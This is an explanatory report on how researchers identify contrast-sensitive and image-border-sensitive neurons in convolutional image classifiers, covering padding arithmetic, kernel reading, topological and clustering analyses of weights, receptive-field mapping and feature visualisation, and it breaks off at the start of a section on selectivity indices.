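# Finding contrast-aware and border-aware neurons in convolutional networks

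## What is a contrast-aware or border-aware neuron?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into an output, such as a label for what the image shows, by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small filters, which researchers call neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside all the neurons at once until the network's outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Some neurons turn out to respond to differences in brightness, colour or texture, some to the outlines of objects, and some to the edge of the image itself. "Contrast-aware" and "border-aware" are names for such neurons, but neither is a standard term, and "contrast", "border" and "aware" can each mean more than one thing.

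### How a convolutional neuron computes its output

A neuron's main component is its kernel, a small grid of weights. The network lays the kernel over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and sums the products. It then adds one further learned number, the bias. Many networks next replace any negative result with zero, a step that goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The result is the neuron's activation at that position. For a single row of pixels x, a kernel of three weights w and a bias b:

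activation at position i = max(0, b + w₁·xᵢ₋₁ + w₂·xᵢ + w₃·xᵢ₊₁)

The kernel then moves to the next position, and the calculation repeats with the same weights. The activations from all positions in an image form the neuron's feature map. For a colour image, the kernel has depth as well as height and width, so a 3×3 kernel in the first layer has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue. In later layers, the input is the previous layer's feature maps, and the kernel has one slice for each map. Researchers also use "unit", "filter", "channel" and sometimes "kernel" for what this report calls a neuron.

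The kernel (−1, 0, 1), with no bias and, for the moment, no ReLU, subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Applied to a row of six pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, it outputs 0, 40, 40, 0. The output is 0 where the brightness is constant and 40 at the two positions on either side of the step.

Six pixels have become four numbers, because the kernel needs a neighbour on each side. A second layer of the same kind would leave two, too few for a third layer. The end pixels also count for less, because each enters only one sum, while the third and fourth pixels each enter three. Padding surrounds the input with extra values so that the kernel fits at every pixel. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) gives the shrinking output and the loss of information at the corners as the reasons for padding. The extra values are usually zeros, and *Padding Aware Neurons*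 (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) calls zero padding the most popular type by far.

With a zero added at each end, the output becomes 10, 0, 40, 40, 0, −50. The 10 on the left is 10 minus a padded zero, and the −50 on the right is a padded zero minus 50. Nothing in the picture at either end explains these two values.

A neuron's measured response depends on whether a researcher reads it before or after bias and ReLU are applied. ReLU alone sets the −50 to zero and keeps the 10. A bias of −15 followed by ReLU sets both end responses to zero and leaves 25 at the two edge positions. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues plot negative activations for several neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and a ReLU would have set those to zero.

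An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer of the example, the receptive field is three pixels wide. A second-layer neuron with a kernel of the same width combines three first-layer activations, which together depend on five pixels, and a third-layer neuron depends on seven. The effects of padding spread inwards in the same way. After ReLU, the first layer's output is 10, 0, 40, 40, 0, 0. If a second layer applies (−1, 0, 1) again, the result at the second position is 40 − 10 = 30. Without the padding's contribution of 10, it would have been 40. The second kernel covers no padding at that position, but its result still depends on how close the image border is.

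### Edge, boundary and image border

The step from 10 to 50 is an edge, a place where brightness or colour changes abruptly. It could be the rim of a white cup against a dark table, or it could be a shadow on a bare wall or a stripe on a shirt. The kernel gives 40 in every case.

A boundary is a place where one object, surface or texture ends and another begins. It may or may not appear in the pixels as a jump in brightness. Vision scientists call a boundary second-order when texture, blur or fineness of detail changes across it but average brightness does not. Entezari and Bair (2019) examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found units selective for boundaries between regions that differ in blur.

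The image border is the outer limit of the picture, and its position depends on where someone pointed the camera or cropped the photograph. A row of six grey pixels, all with value 30, contains no edge or boundary, but with zero padding the kernel still gives 30, 0, 0, 0, 0, −30.

Writers use "border" for all three, and they use the other words interchangeably too. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* uses "boundary effect" for what happens at the image border. Researchers who study animal vision write about texture borders and about border ownership, which is a neuron's preference for a boundary whose object lies on one particular side. *Padding Aware Neurons* treats the padding itself as a vertical or horizontal edge, and the neurons that respond to it as a type of edge detector.

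Arithmetic supports that last usage. At the left end of the padded row, the kernel covers the values 0, 10, 10. A black pixel next to two dark grey ones in the middle of a picture would produce the same three values and the same output of 10, so a first-layer neuron cannot distinguish a padded zero from a zero in the picture. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues therefore expect that a row or column of zeros inserted anywhere in an input would activate the neurons they describe. Straight black lines along a whole row or column are rare in photographs, however, whereas padding is present in the same places for every image.

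The meaning of zero also varies. Many networks subtract an average brightness from the image before the first layer, so zero means mid-grey instead of black. Centred on its mean of 30, the example row becomes −20, −20, −20, 20, 20, 20, and the padded output is −20, 0, 40, 40, 0, −20. The response to the edge is unchanged, but the response at the left end has changed sign and the one at the right end has shrunk by more than half. Deeper in a network that uses ReLU, a zero usually means that an earlier neuron did not respond, so padding there imitates a strip where no earlier neuron responded.

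### Local and global contrast

Contrast is the size of a difference in brightness or colour. Local contrast compares neighbouring regions, such as the third and fourth pixels of the row, which differ by 40. Global contrast is one number for a whole image, and there are two common ways to compute it. Michelson contrast uses only the brightest and darkest values:

(Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin)

Root-mean-square (RMS) contrast is the standard deviation of all the brightness values, which some authors divide by the mean. The table gives both measures for four rows of pixels, without dividing RMS contrast by the mean. It also gives each row's output from the kernel (−1, 0, 1) with zero padding.

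| Row of pixels | Michelson | RMS | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 | 0.67 | 20 | 10, 0, 40, 40, 0, −50 |
| 20, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40 | 0.33 | 10 | 20, 0, 20, 20, 0, −40 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 50 | 0.67 | 14.9 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 40, −10 |
| 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50 | 0.67 | 20 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 0, −10 |

The row 20, 20, 20, 40, 40, 40 is the original with its contrast halved around the mean. Both measures halve, and so does the response at the edge, from 40 to 20. This proportionality is a property of the bare kernel. With the bias of −15 and a ReLU the response would fall from 25 to 5, a fifth of its former size, so a neuron's sensitivity to contrast depends on its bias as well as its weights. The end responses go their own way: the left one doubles and the right one shrinks only slightly, because each depends on the brightness of the pixel beside it and not on any contrast within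 the picture. (In a network that first subtracts the mean they would halve along with everything else.)

A dark row with a single bright pixel at the end has the same Michelson contrast as the original row but lower RMS contrast, which is one reason to check which measure a study used. The alternating row contains the same six values as the original, so both global measures are unchanged. Every pair of neighbours differs by 40, so local contrast is as high as these values allow. The kernel still gives 0 throughout the interior, because the pixels to the left and right of each position are equal. A neuron can therefore track contrast closely in one arrangement of pixels and give no response in another.

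Experiments on whole images mostly vary global contrast. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, presented the same images at different levels of contrast to eight networks, including versions of VGG and Inception, and analysed the activations in their convolutional layers. Lowering an image's global contrast this way also lowers every local contrast in it. A drop in a neuron's activation therefore does not by itself show that the neuron responds to anything about the image as a whole, because the neuron may be responding to one small edge.

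### Where the phrase comes from

Víctor Badenas Crespo used the two terms together in the title of his 2022 master's thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, *Detection and location of contrast-aware and border-aware neurons in convolutional neural networks*. Garriga Estradé had worked on a related problem in a 2019 master's thesis at the same university, *Studying the characterization of deep CNN neurons*, searching for patterns in neurons' weights, among other approaches. The university's record lists Dario Garcia-Gasulla as a contributor to the 2019 thesis. He is also the first author of *Padding Aware Neurons*, which appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023.

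The 2023 paper cites both theses in one sentence, where its authors explain that they worked from activations rather than kernels because of the complexity of high-dimensional kernels. In the acknowledgements they mention earlier collaborations with Garriga and Badenas, "trying to locate PANs using kernel values". A PAN, or padding aware neuron, is one whose activations at the padded image border differ distinctly from those elsewhere. The acknowledgement suggests that the "border" in "border-aware" was the image border, or at least included it. The paper reports none of the 2022 thesis's results and studies only border-aware neurons, under the narrower name "padding aware".

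### What "aware" claims

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues count a neuron as padding aware if it activates distinctively on padded areas, "be it strongly or weakly". A neuron therefore qualifies whether its activations at the border are unusually high or unusually low. The word "aware" doesn't imply knowledge or purpose. People who call a neuron an edge detector or a border detector can be making any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

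The weakest condition is that the neuron responds to the pattern, meaning that its activation changes when the pattern is present. The example kernel meets this condition for edges, but the condition is easy to meet, especially at the image border. For example, a kernel that averages three pixels, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), turns the uniform row of 30s into 20, 30, 30, 30, 30, 20. Its output changes at both ends, although it is only a blurring filter and nobody would call it a border detector.

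A stronger claim is that the neuron is selective, meaning that it responds to the pattern and to little else. One image cannot establish this. For example, if the kernel is reversed to (1, 0, −1) and followed by a ReLU, the original row yields 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 50, with a response only at the right-hand image border. On the reversed row 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10, the same neuron yields 0, 0, 40, 40, 0, 10, so it responds four times as strongly to an ordinary edge as to the border. The size of one activation also doesn't identify its cause. Because the original kernel's middle weight is zero, it gives 40 both for the patch 10, 10, 50, which is an edge, and for 10, 200, 50, which is a bright line.

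*Curve Detectors* (2020), an article on neurons that respond to curved lines, says researchers widely agree that edge-detecting filters often form in the first convolutional layer. They may be agreeing on a looser claim than it appears, because even one kind of edge, a diagonal across a patch of five by five pixels, comes in millions of distinct pixel patterns, according to *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). A first-layer neuron has only a weighted sum to separate those patterns from everything that is not a diagonal edge. The names given to neurons in later layers have the same problem. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that react to transitions from fine detail to coarse, and their name is a good one only to the extent that other patterns don't activate them. *Curve Detectors* accepts that not every neuron is meaningful,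 and it aims partly to persuade sceptics that curve detectors exist.

The strongest claim about a neuron is that the network uses its response. Later layers multiply each activation by their own weights, so even a perfectly selective neuron has almost no influence on the output if those weights are close to zero, while a less selective one may have a large influence. Recording activations cannot show whether the network uses a response. Testing that requires changing the neuron and checking whether the output changes, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did when they replaced the zero padding of the neurons they had identified and compared the network's predictions before and after. Such evidence is scarcer than evidence that a neuron responds to a feature. In *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis on computer vision models, Bykov (2026) writes that the concepts networks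 encode and the role of those concepts in decisions are still generally unknown.

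## Can these neurons be found by reading their weights?

In the first layer, these neurons can often be found by reading their weights. A first-layer neuron's activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its weights show which patches will raise the activation and which will leave it at zero, without running an image through the network. This becomes much harder after the first layer, partly because the kernels get larger and their weights no longer multiply pixels. Researchers have tried to address this by sorting kernels in bulk and by studying a type of network with far smaller kernels.

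### What a small kernel reveals

The sum of a kernel's weights alone shows how it responds to uniform changes in brightness. If every pixel in a patch brightens by the same amount, the output changes by that amount times the sum. A kernel whose weights sum to zero therefore outputs zero, before bias, on any uniform patch and can respond only to differences between pixels. The weights of the averaging kernel (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) sum to one, so its output rises by the same amount as the pixels.

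The positions of a kernel's positive and negative weights determine which differences it detects. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list the Prewitt, Sobel and Laplacian of Gaussian kernels as the most popular edge detectors in image processing. The first two below are Prewitt and Sobel kernels for vertical edges, and the third is a simple centre-surround kernel.

```
  Prewitt          Sobel         Centre-surround
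-1   0   1      -1   0   1       -1  -2  -1
-1   0   1      -2   0   2       -2  12  -2
-1   0   1      -1   0   1       -1  -2  -1
```

Prewitt and Sobel kernels both subtract the left column from the right, and Sobel gives the middle row double weight. The centre-surround kernel compares a pixel with a blurred version of its neighbourhood. It is a small case of a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a broad bell-shaped blur from a narrow one (here the narrow blur is a single pixel). A Laplacian of Gaussian, which blurs the image and then measures how sharply brightness curves at each point, has nearly the same shape. All three kernels sum to zero. Their outputs for five patches of nine pixels are:

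| Patch | Prewitt | Sobel | Centre-surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right column 50, the rest 10 | 120 | 160 | −160 |
| Middle and right columns 50, the rest 10 | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| Bottom row 50, the rest 10 | 0 | 0 | −160 |
| Centre pixel 50, the rest 10 | 0 | 0 | 480 |

The Prewitt and Sobel kernels output zero for a horizontal edge or an isolated bright spot. The centre-surround kernel responds most to the spot, but it also responds to edges of any orientation, negatively on the dark side and positively on the bright side. Reversing all its signs turns this "on-centre" kernel into an "off-centre" one, which responds most to a dark spot.

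In a first-layer kernel for colour images, the relation between the red, green and blue grids also matters. Three identical Prewitt grids detect changes in brightness. A Prewitt grid for red, its negative for green and zeros for blue would respond strongly to an edge between green and red but not to one between black and white. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet, trained without labels on ordinary colour images, in which most first-layer kernels capture only colour. When the researchers passed the images through a Sobel filter before training, the first-layer kernels acted like edge detectors. But the filter's output already measured edges, so even a kernel that merely copied its input would have responded to them.

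### Why later layers are harder to read

Every layer after the first has that complication. If a layer receives 256 feature maps, a neuron with a 3×3 kernel has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. These form 256 slices of nine weights, and each slice multiplies a map that may itself be hard to interpret.

For the row of pixels with one step in brightness, the first layer outputs 0, 40, 40, 0. A second-layer kernel (0, 1, 0) copies those values, so it detects edges even though its weights do not contrast neighbouring positions or sum to zero. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) looks like an edge detector, but here it compares the strength of the edge response on either side, giving 40 and −40. On a map that encoded fur, the same weights would respond where fur begins or ends. The size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to its importance, since a small weight on a map with large activations can contribute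 more than a large weight on a map that is nearly always zero. Researchers have traced the weights that build curve detectors and texture-boundary neurons, but they had to know what the incoming maps encode.

The 2,304 weights are not independent. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) examined VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and found that the slices of one kernel often follow a common "blueprint". It tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern that accounts for the most variation among the slices. If every slice were an exact multiple of one blueprint, 265 numbers would describe the whole kernel, nine for the blueprint and 256 for the multiples. The spatial pattern would then be readable, but the 256 multiples would still refer to maps of unknown meaning.

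### Looking for patterns in bulk

Garriga Estradé tried three approaches in his 2019 thesis: a supervised search for patterns in neurons' weights, clustering, and topological data analysis. In a supervised search, a person generally supplies the categories or examples to look for. Clustering groups similar neurons without predefined groups. Topological data analysis treats a collection of items as a cloud of points and describes the cloud's overall shape, such as whether it has separate pieces or a hole. The abstract names these approaches but gives no results.

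The year before, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) had published a much larger topological study, *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*. They trained over a thousand networks. Nearly all were small, with one or two convolutional layers, and learned from handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) or small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). For ImageNet, the researchers analysed the existing networks VGG16 and VGG19.

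They cut every kernel into 3×3 slices and treated each slice's nine weights as the coordinates of a point. They subtracted each slice's mean and scaled all slices to the same length, so that only the pattern remained. In most experiments they then kept only the points in the most crowded regions, measured by the distance to, for example, the 200th nearest neighbour. A program named Mapper sorted these points into overlapping bins, grouped similar points within each bin, and linked any two groups that shared a point. To check the resulting graph, they also computed persistent homology, which joins points at increasing distances and records the range over which each loop lasts. A loop that lasts over a wide range is unlikely to be noise.

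For 100 networks trained on MNIST, the densest 30% of the 6,400 first-layer kernels formed a single loop. Each kernel on it was an edge detector, and its neighbours detected edges at slightly different angles. The Prewitt kernel shows why such a set should close into a circle. Call it P, and call the version for horizontal edges Q. Then

cos θ · P + sin θ · Q

is an edge detector whose orientation depends on θ, and after 360° it is P again.

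The same circle appeared in many of the layers examined, but not all. On colour CIFAR-10 images it appeared in the first layer, and separately in the red, green and blue slices. On grey versions of those images, fully trained first layers had five clusters and no significant circle, but the second layer had a significant circle. During training on grey images, the circle formed in the first layer after 400 batches, broke apart by 500, and began to appear in the second layer at 2,000. In VGG16, the first layer had too few slices to analyse. The circle was the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12 but not in layer 13, and several of the later layers also contained patterns not found in the model that Carlsson and others had earlier built from patches of natural images.

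This is good evidence that edge-like slices are common even deep in a network, but weaker evidence about neurons. The circle in layers 3 to 12 of VGG16 describes the densest 30% of slices, and the filter's settings varied between experiments. Subtracting the mean also forces every slice to sum to zero, which hides any response to uniform brightness. A neuron in VGG16's deeper layers combines hundreds of slices, so finding an edge pattern in one of them doesn't show that the neuron is an edge detector.

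Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson tested whether the circle is useful. They fixed a network's first layer to evenly spaced kernels from an ideal circle, trained the rest on MNIST, and tested it on the house numbers in SVHN. Its accuracy was 28%, compared with 11% for a normally trained network and 12% for one with a fixed random first layer. That is a large difference, though 28% is still poor for a choice among ten digits. Supplying the outputs of circle kernels alongside the raw pixels also made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. These experiments show that edge kernels help when someone installs them, but they don't show how a trained network uses the edge kernels it has learned.

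### Networks with one kernel per channel

Some networks avoid the pile of slices altogether. A depthwise separable convolution splits the work of a normal layer into two steps. In the depthwise step, each incoming map gets one small kernel of its own, and the result is one outgoing map. In the pointwise step, the layer mixes these maps at each position, using one weight per map and no spatial pattern. With X for the incoming maps, Y for the outgoing maps, K for the small grids, W for the mixing weights and ∗ for sliding a grid over a map:

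regular layer: Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

depthwise separable layer: Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

A regular convolutional layer with 256 input maps and 256 output maps has 65,536 grids of spatial weights. A depthwise layer with 256 maps has 256 grids. With 3×3 kernels, that makes 2,304 spatial weights in the whole layer, as many as a single neuron has in the regular layer. Each depthwise neuron has one grid, which a person can inspect by eye.

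Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, made that comparison. Random samples of kernels from the regular networks VGG, ResNet and DenseNet looked structureless to them. Kernels from depthwise networks had clear patterns in every layer they examined. (The first result isn't necessarily in conflict with the circle in VGG16, since a circle formed by the densest slices can be invisible in a random handful.)

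To sort the depthwise kernels, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on more than a million 5×5 kernels and more than a million 7×7 kernels. The autoencoder compressed each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1. They decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers to get a continuous series of typical kernels, then marked and named the recurring shapes by eye. The 7×7 kernels had ten such shapes: on-centre and off-centre kernels, a cross-shaped variant of each, and edge- or bar-like derivatives of both. A first derivative of a difference of Gaussians is positive on one side and negative on the other, much like a smoothed Prewitt kernel, while a second derivative has a central bar between two flanks of opposite sign.

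They counted a kernel as classified if it came close enough to one of the decoded shapes. The shares for several networks with 7×7 kernels, all from 2022 or 2023, were:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
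| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

Babaiee and colleagues set a fairly generous limit for classifying 7×7 kernels, a cosine dissimilarity of 0.3. If that means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, a kernel could qualify with a correlation of 0.7, which leaves about half of its variation unexplained. They also conclude that more accurate networks generally have more classifiable kernels. ConvMixer fits this pattern, but within ConvNeXt V2 the share of classifiable kernels falls as accuracy rises. Training on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset does raise that share, to 96.6% for the Large version.

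In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 6,624 depthwise kernels, on-centre and off-centre shapes were the most common overall, followed by crosses, first derivatives and, rarely, second derivatives. Crosses became more frequent with depth and made up almost all the common patterns in the last layer, but the team could not explain them. The weights of the first-derivative kernels summed to about zero, as an edge detector's should. The crosses had much larger sums, so they must also respond to uniform regions of a map.

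The shapes varied somewhat with kernel size. EfficientNet-B4, which has 5×5 kernels, had few crosses but did have a set of solid squares in the upper-left or lower-right corner, concentrated in one layer. The autoencoder worked badly on 3×3 kernels, so the team used a simpler clustering method for MobileNetV3 and again found centre-surround and first-derivative shapes.

### A few shapes for every layer

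If the same shapes recur everywhere, one layer's kernels might work in another. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues tested this in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024). They split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes, trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made ones, and copied its depthwise kernels into a new network. They froze the copies and trained the rest of the network on the natural classes. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one that learned its own kernels. Shuffling the copied kernels across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2%, and repeating the first three layers' kernels throughout the network gave 86.9% again.

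Their next paper, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), reduced a set of 50 decoded shapes to eight. They repeatedly removed the shape whose removal hurt ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy least, and accuracy collapsed only when about eight were left. After refining the selection, they replaced every kernel f in several trained networks with the nearest a·g + b, where g is one of the eight shapes and a and b are single numbers. Without retraining, the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which originally had 49,632 kernels, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. HorNet Tiny, which was not used in the selection, fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. With eight random kernels, every network's accuracy was 1% or less. When the team instead trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight shapes frozen and only b adjustable, it reached 82.7%, slightly above the 82.5% of the version with learned kernels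 and no extra pretraining.

Babaiee and colleagues describe the eight as four central-difference operators, two first derivatives of a Gaussian, a difference of Gaussians and a narrow Gaussian. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to idealised receptive fields from scale-space theory, the mathematics of viewing an image at different levels of blur. These labels are approximate. In the first central-difference kernel, the weight one pixel below the centre is 0.94, the centre weight is −0.23, and no other weight exceeds 0.12 in size, so the kernel mostly copies the value below the centre and subtracts a little of the centre value. Adding the number b to all 49 weights also adds a response to the patch's average, so a kernel with a perfect edge or centre-surround pattern may still respond to a uniform region.

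The transfer results also limit what anyone can learn about a neuron from its depthwise kernel. If kernels can move between layers with almost no loss in performance once the other weights have adapted, they cannot determine whether a neuron responds to fur or to wheels. An on-centre kernel deep in ConvNeXt shows that the neuron compares a feature at one point with the same feature nearby, but not what that feature is.

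Border-aware neurons pose a similar problem. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expected the kernel of a padding aware neuron to respond most to a contrast at its rim, whereas ordinary edge detectors respond most to one at the centre. They objected to reading kernels because of the high number of dimensions, but this applies most to ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, two of the three networks they studied. The third, MobileNetV3, is depthwise, and many of its kernels have only nine weights. Even there, whether a strip of padding zeros stands out depends on how often the incoming map is zero in the middle of the picture, and that information is in the activations.

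## How are neurons identified from their responses?

To identify a neuron from its activations, researchers run images through the network and look for what the images that activate it strongly have in common. The procedures differ mainly in whether an experimenter draws the images, picks them from a collection of photographs, or has a program construct them. None of the procedures below changes the neuron, so they can show at most that it responds to a pattern or is selective for it. Several work much better for objects than for edges.

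### Locating the receptive field

The sizes of the kernels and the steps in which they move determine a neuron's largest possible receptive field. Much of that field may have little effect on the neuron's response, so researchers also measure the part that matters. Physiologists do this in animals by moving a bar of light around a screen until the neuron responds. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested whether bars can also map receptive fields in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18.

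Fu showed each neuron 33,984 black or white bars of various lengths, widths, orientations and positions, and kept those that produced at least half of the strongest bar response. Fu then added these bars into a map, weighting each by the response it produced. For comparison, Fu made a second map from the 100 photograph patches that activated the neuron most, using guided backpropagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels that raised it. To check the second map, Fu covered small squares of the patches with noise and measured how much the activation changed. The results agreed almost perfectly with those from guided backpropagation.

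The bars worked fairly well in AlexNet's second layer, where the horizontal centres of the bar maps and comparison maps correlated at 0.81. The correlation fell quickly in deeper layers. VGG16 behaved similarly, while in ResNet18 the correlation rose and fell from layer to layer for reasons that remain unclear. Fu's main explanation is that bars are weak stimuli. No AlexNet neuron responded more strongly to a bar than to its best photograph, and for most neurons the best bar produced less than half the average response to the ten best photographs. Colour explained some individual failures. For example, one third-layer neuron preferred magenta spots. Black and white bars put its receptive field on the wrong side, and coloured bars corrected the error. But even with coloured bars, the maps got worse in deeper layers.

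An experimenter who is wrong about the location of a neuron's receptive field can wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to edges. Suppose a neuron with the averaging kernel (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) covers the first three pixels of the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, but the experimenter believes it covers the middle. The neuron outputs 10 for this row and 50 for its mirror image, which looks like a preference for edges with the bright side on the left. But the edge is outside the receptive field in both cases, so the neuron is responding only to brightness.

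Even a correct map shows only where a neuron responds, not what it responds to. Location does matter for border-aware neurons, though. In the last few layers of ResNet18, the largest possible receptive field is bigger than the image, so every activation there could depend on padding.

### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of a stimulus while the others stay fixed. For example, the Prewitt kernel for vertical edges can be applied to a patch that brightens by g per pixel in one direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the horizontal, the right column is brighter than the left by 2g·cos θ in each of the three rows, so the output is 6g·cos θ.

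| Direction of brightening | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel alone, g = 10 | 60 | 52 | 30 | 0 |
| With a bias of −30 and ReLU, g = 10 | 30 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| With a bias of −30 and ReLU, g = 20 | 90 | 74 | 30 | 0 |

The bias narrows the orientation tuning curve, and higher contrast widens it again. At 60°, the neuron does not respond at low contrast but reaches a third of its maximum response at high contrast. An experimenter who measures orientation tuning at only one contrast may therefore mistake an effect of that contrast for a fixed property of the neuron.

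Synthetic stimuli are nevertheless the most direct way to test whether a neuron is selective for a boundary, because the experimenter can change the texture across it and leave the average brightness alone, or swap light and dark and leave the outline alone. Fu demonstrated the second kind of change with a square and two input channels of a second-layer AlexNet neuron. One channel carried the output of a first-layer filter that preferred dark-to-light edges, and the other carried the output of a filter with the opposite preference. The two versions of the square produced nearly identical feature maps. (The complete neuron has many more channels, so the demonstration establishes a possible mechanism and not the neuron's full behaviour.)

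This approach is limited because experimenters test only the patterns they have thought of. A neuron may have a clear tuning curve for edges but respond far more strongly to something that nobody showed it. Fu suspects that many neurons respond best to a combination of texture, colour and shape, which would explain why bars did so poorly.

### The images that activate a neuron most

Photographs can reveal that a neuron responds to patterns nobody thought of. Researchers usually run a large collection through the network, rank the images by the neuron's activation, and look at the top few. Fu used 50,000 photographs and kept only the patch from each that activated the neuron most, because comparing every patch of every photograph would have taken too much computation.

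A neuron's top images may share something that only appears alongside what activates the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds to spider webs. Nearly all its top images also contain a spider, and methods that rely on those images alone named it "spider" or "garden spider". The fifth-ranked image, a web with no spider, revealed the mistake. A boundary is harder to separate from its object, because you can photograph a web without a spider but not the outline of a cup without the cup.

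Ranking also favours high contrast. An edge-detecting kernel responds more strongly to larger steps in brightness, so its top images will have the starkest edges, perhaps zebras, printed text and window frames. We cannot tell from these images whether the neuron responds to all vertical edges, only to stark ones, or to zebras. Including images with intermediate and minimum activations would help. For one second-layer AlexNet neuron, Fu found that the top patches had a bright spot on the left, while the most suppressive patches had bright spots in the middle and nothing on the left.

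Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used a statistical test on the activations to find padding-aware neurons. Top images are particularly poor for this purpose, since some neurons count as padding aware because their activations at the border are unusually low.

### Feature visualisation

In feature visualisation, a program constructs an image that activates the neuron strongly. It usually starts from noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, and changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

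new image = old image + η · (∂ activation / ∂ image)

Here η is a small step size, and the program repeats this update many times. For the Prewitt kernel, the derivative is the kernel itself, so each update darkens the left column and brightens the right one until the pixels reach their limits. The middle column keeps its starting noise because its weights are zero. Published methods add constraints to make the results look more natural.

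This avoids one problem with photographs, because the procedure adds a zebra to the image only if a zebra raises the activation. But it tends to push contrast to the maximum, so the picture doesn't show how the neuron responds to faint edges.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can fake such visualisations. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a classifier that distinguished photographs from images produced while building a visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. A neuron in the circuit copied the network's response to feathers when given a photograph, and its response to doughnuts when given a constructed image. The neuron's visualisation therefore showed a doughnut, although it ignored doughnuts in photographs. When they used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer,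 the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

Most networks have not been tampered with, so a second experiment matters more. Geirhos and colleagues took visualisations for the last layer of an ordinary InceptionV1, where each neuron represents a known class, passed them back through the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, so the network processed a visualisation for the cat neuron differently from a photograph of a cat, even though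 both activated that neuron.

This is strong evidence about visualisations of class neurons, but it does not apply directly to edge detectors. Early neurons have few layers before them in which the routes could differ, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could have different low-level features from a photograph. They did not run the check on early neurons.

Their theoretical argument applies to any layer. A function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, are little help in predicting the values in between. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting this information can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than guessing the midpoint of the range. The Prewitt and Sobel kernels are a mild example. If pixels run from 0 to 1, both kernels give their highest output when the left column is black and the right column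 is white, and their lowest when the columns are reversed. Multiplying the Prewitt kernel by 4/3 gives it the same extreme values as Sobel, 4 and −4. But for a black patch with one white pixel at the right of the middle row, Sobel gives 2 and the scaled Prewitt gives about 1.33.

The proof concerns the worst case, and feature visualisation may be much more reliable for trained neurons. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using it to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and looking at dataset images as well. A visualisation that suggests an edge or boundary neuron is a good reason to test that neuron with synthetic stimuli, but it does not adequately replace the test.

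### Selectivity indices

A selectivity index compares two sets of responses with a single number. A common choice is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the average response to the preferred pattern and b is the average response to others. It ranges from −1 to 1 if activations are never negative.

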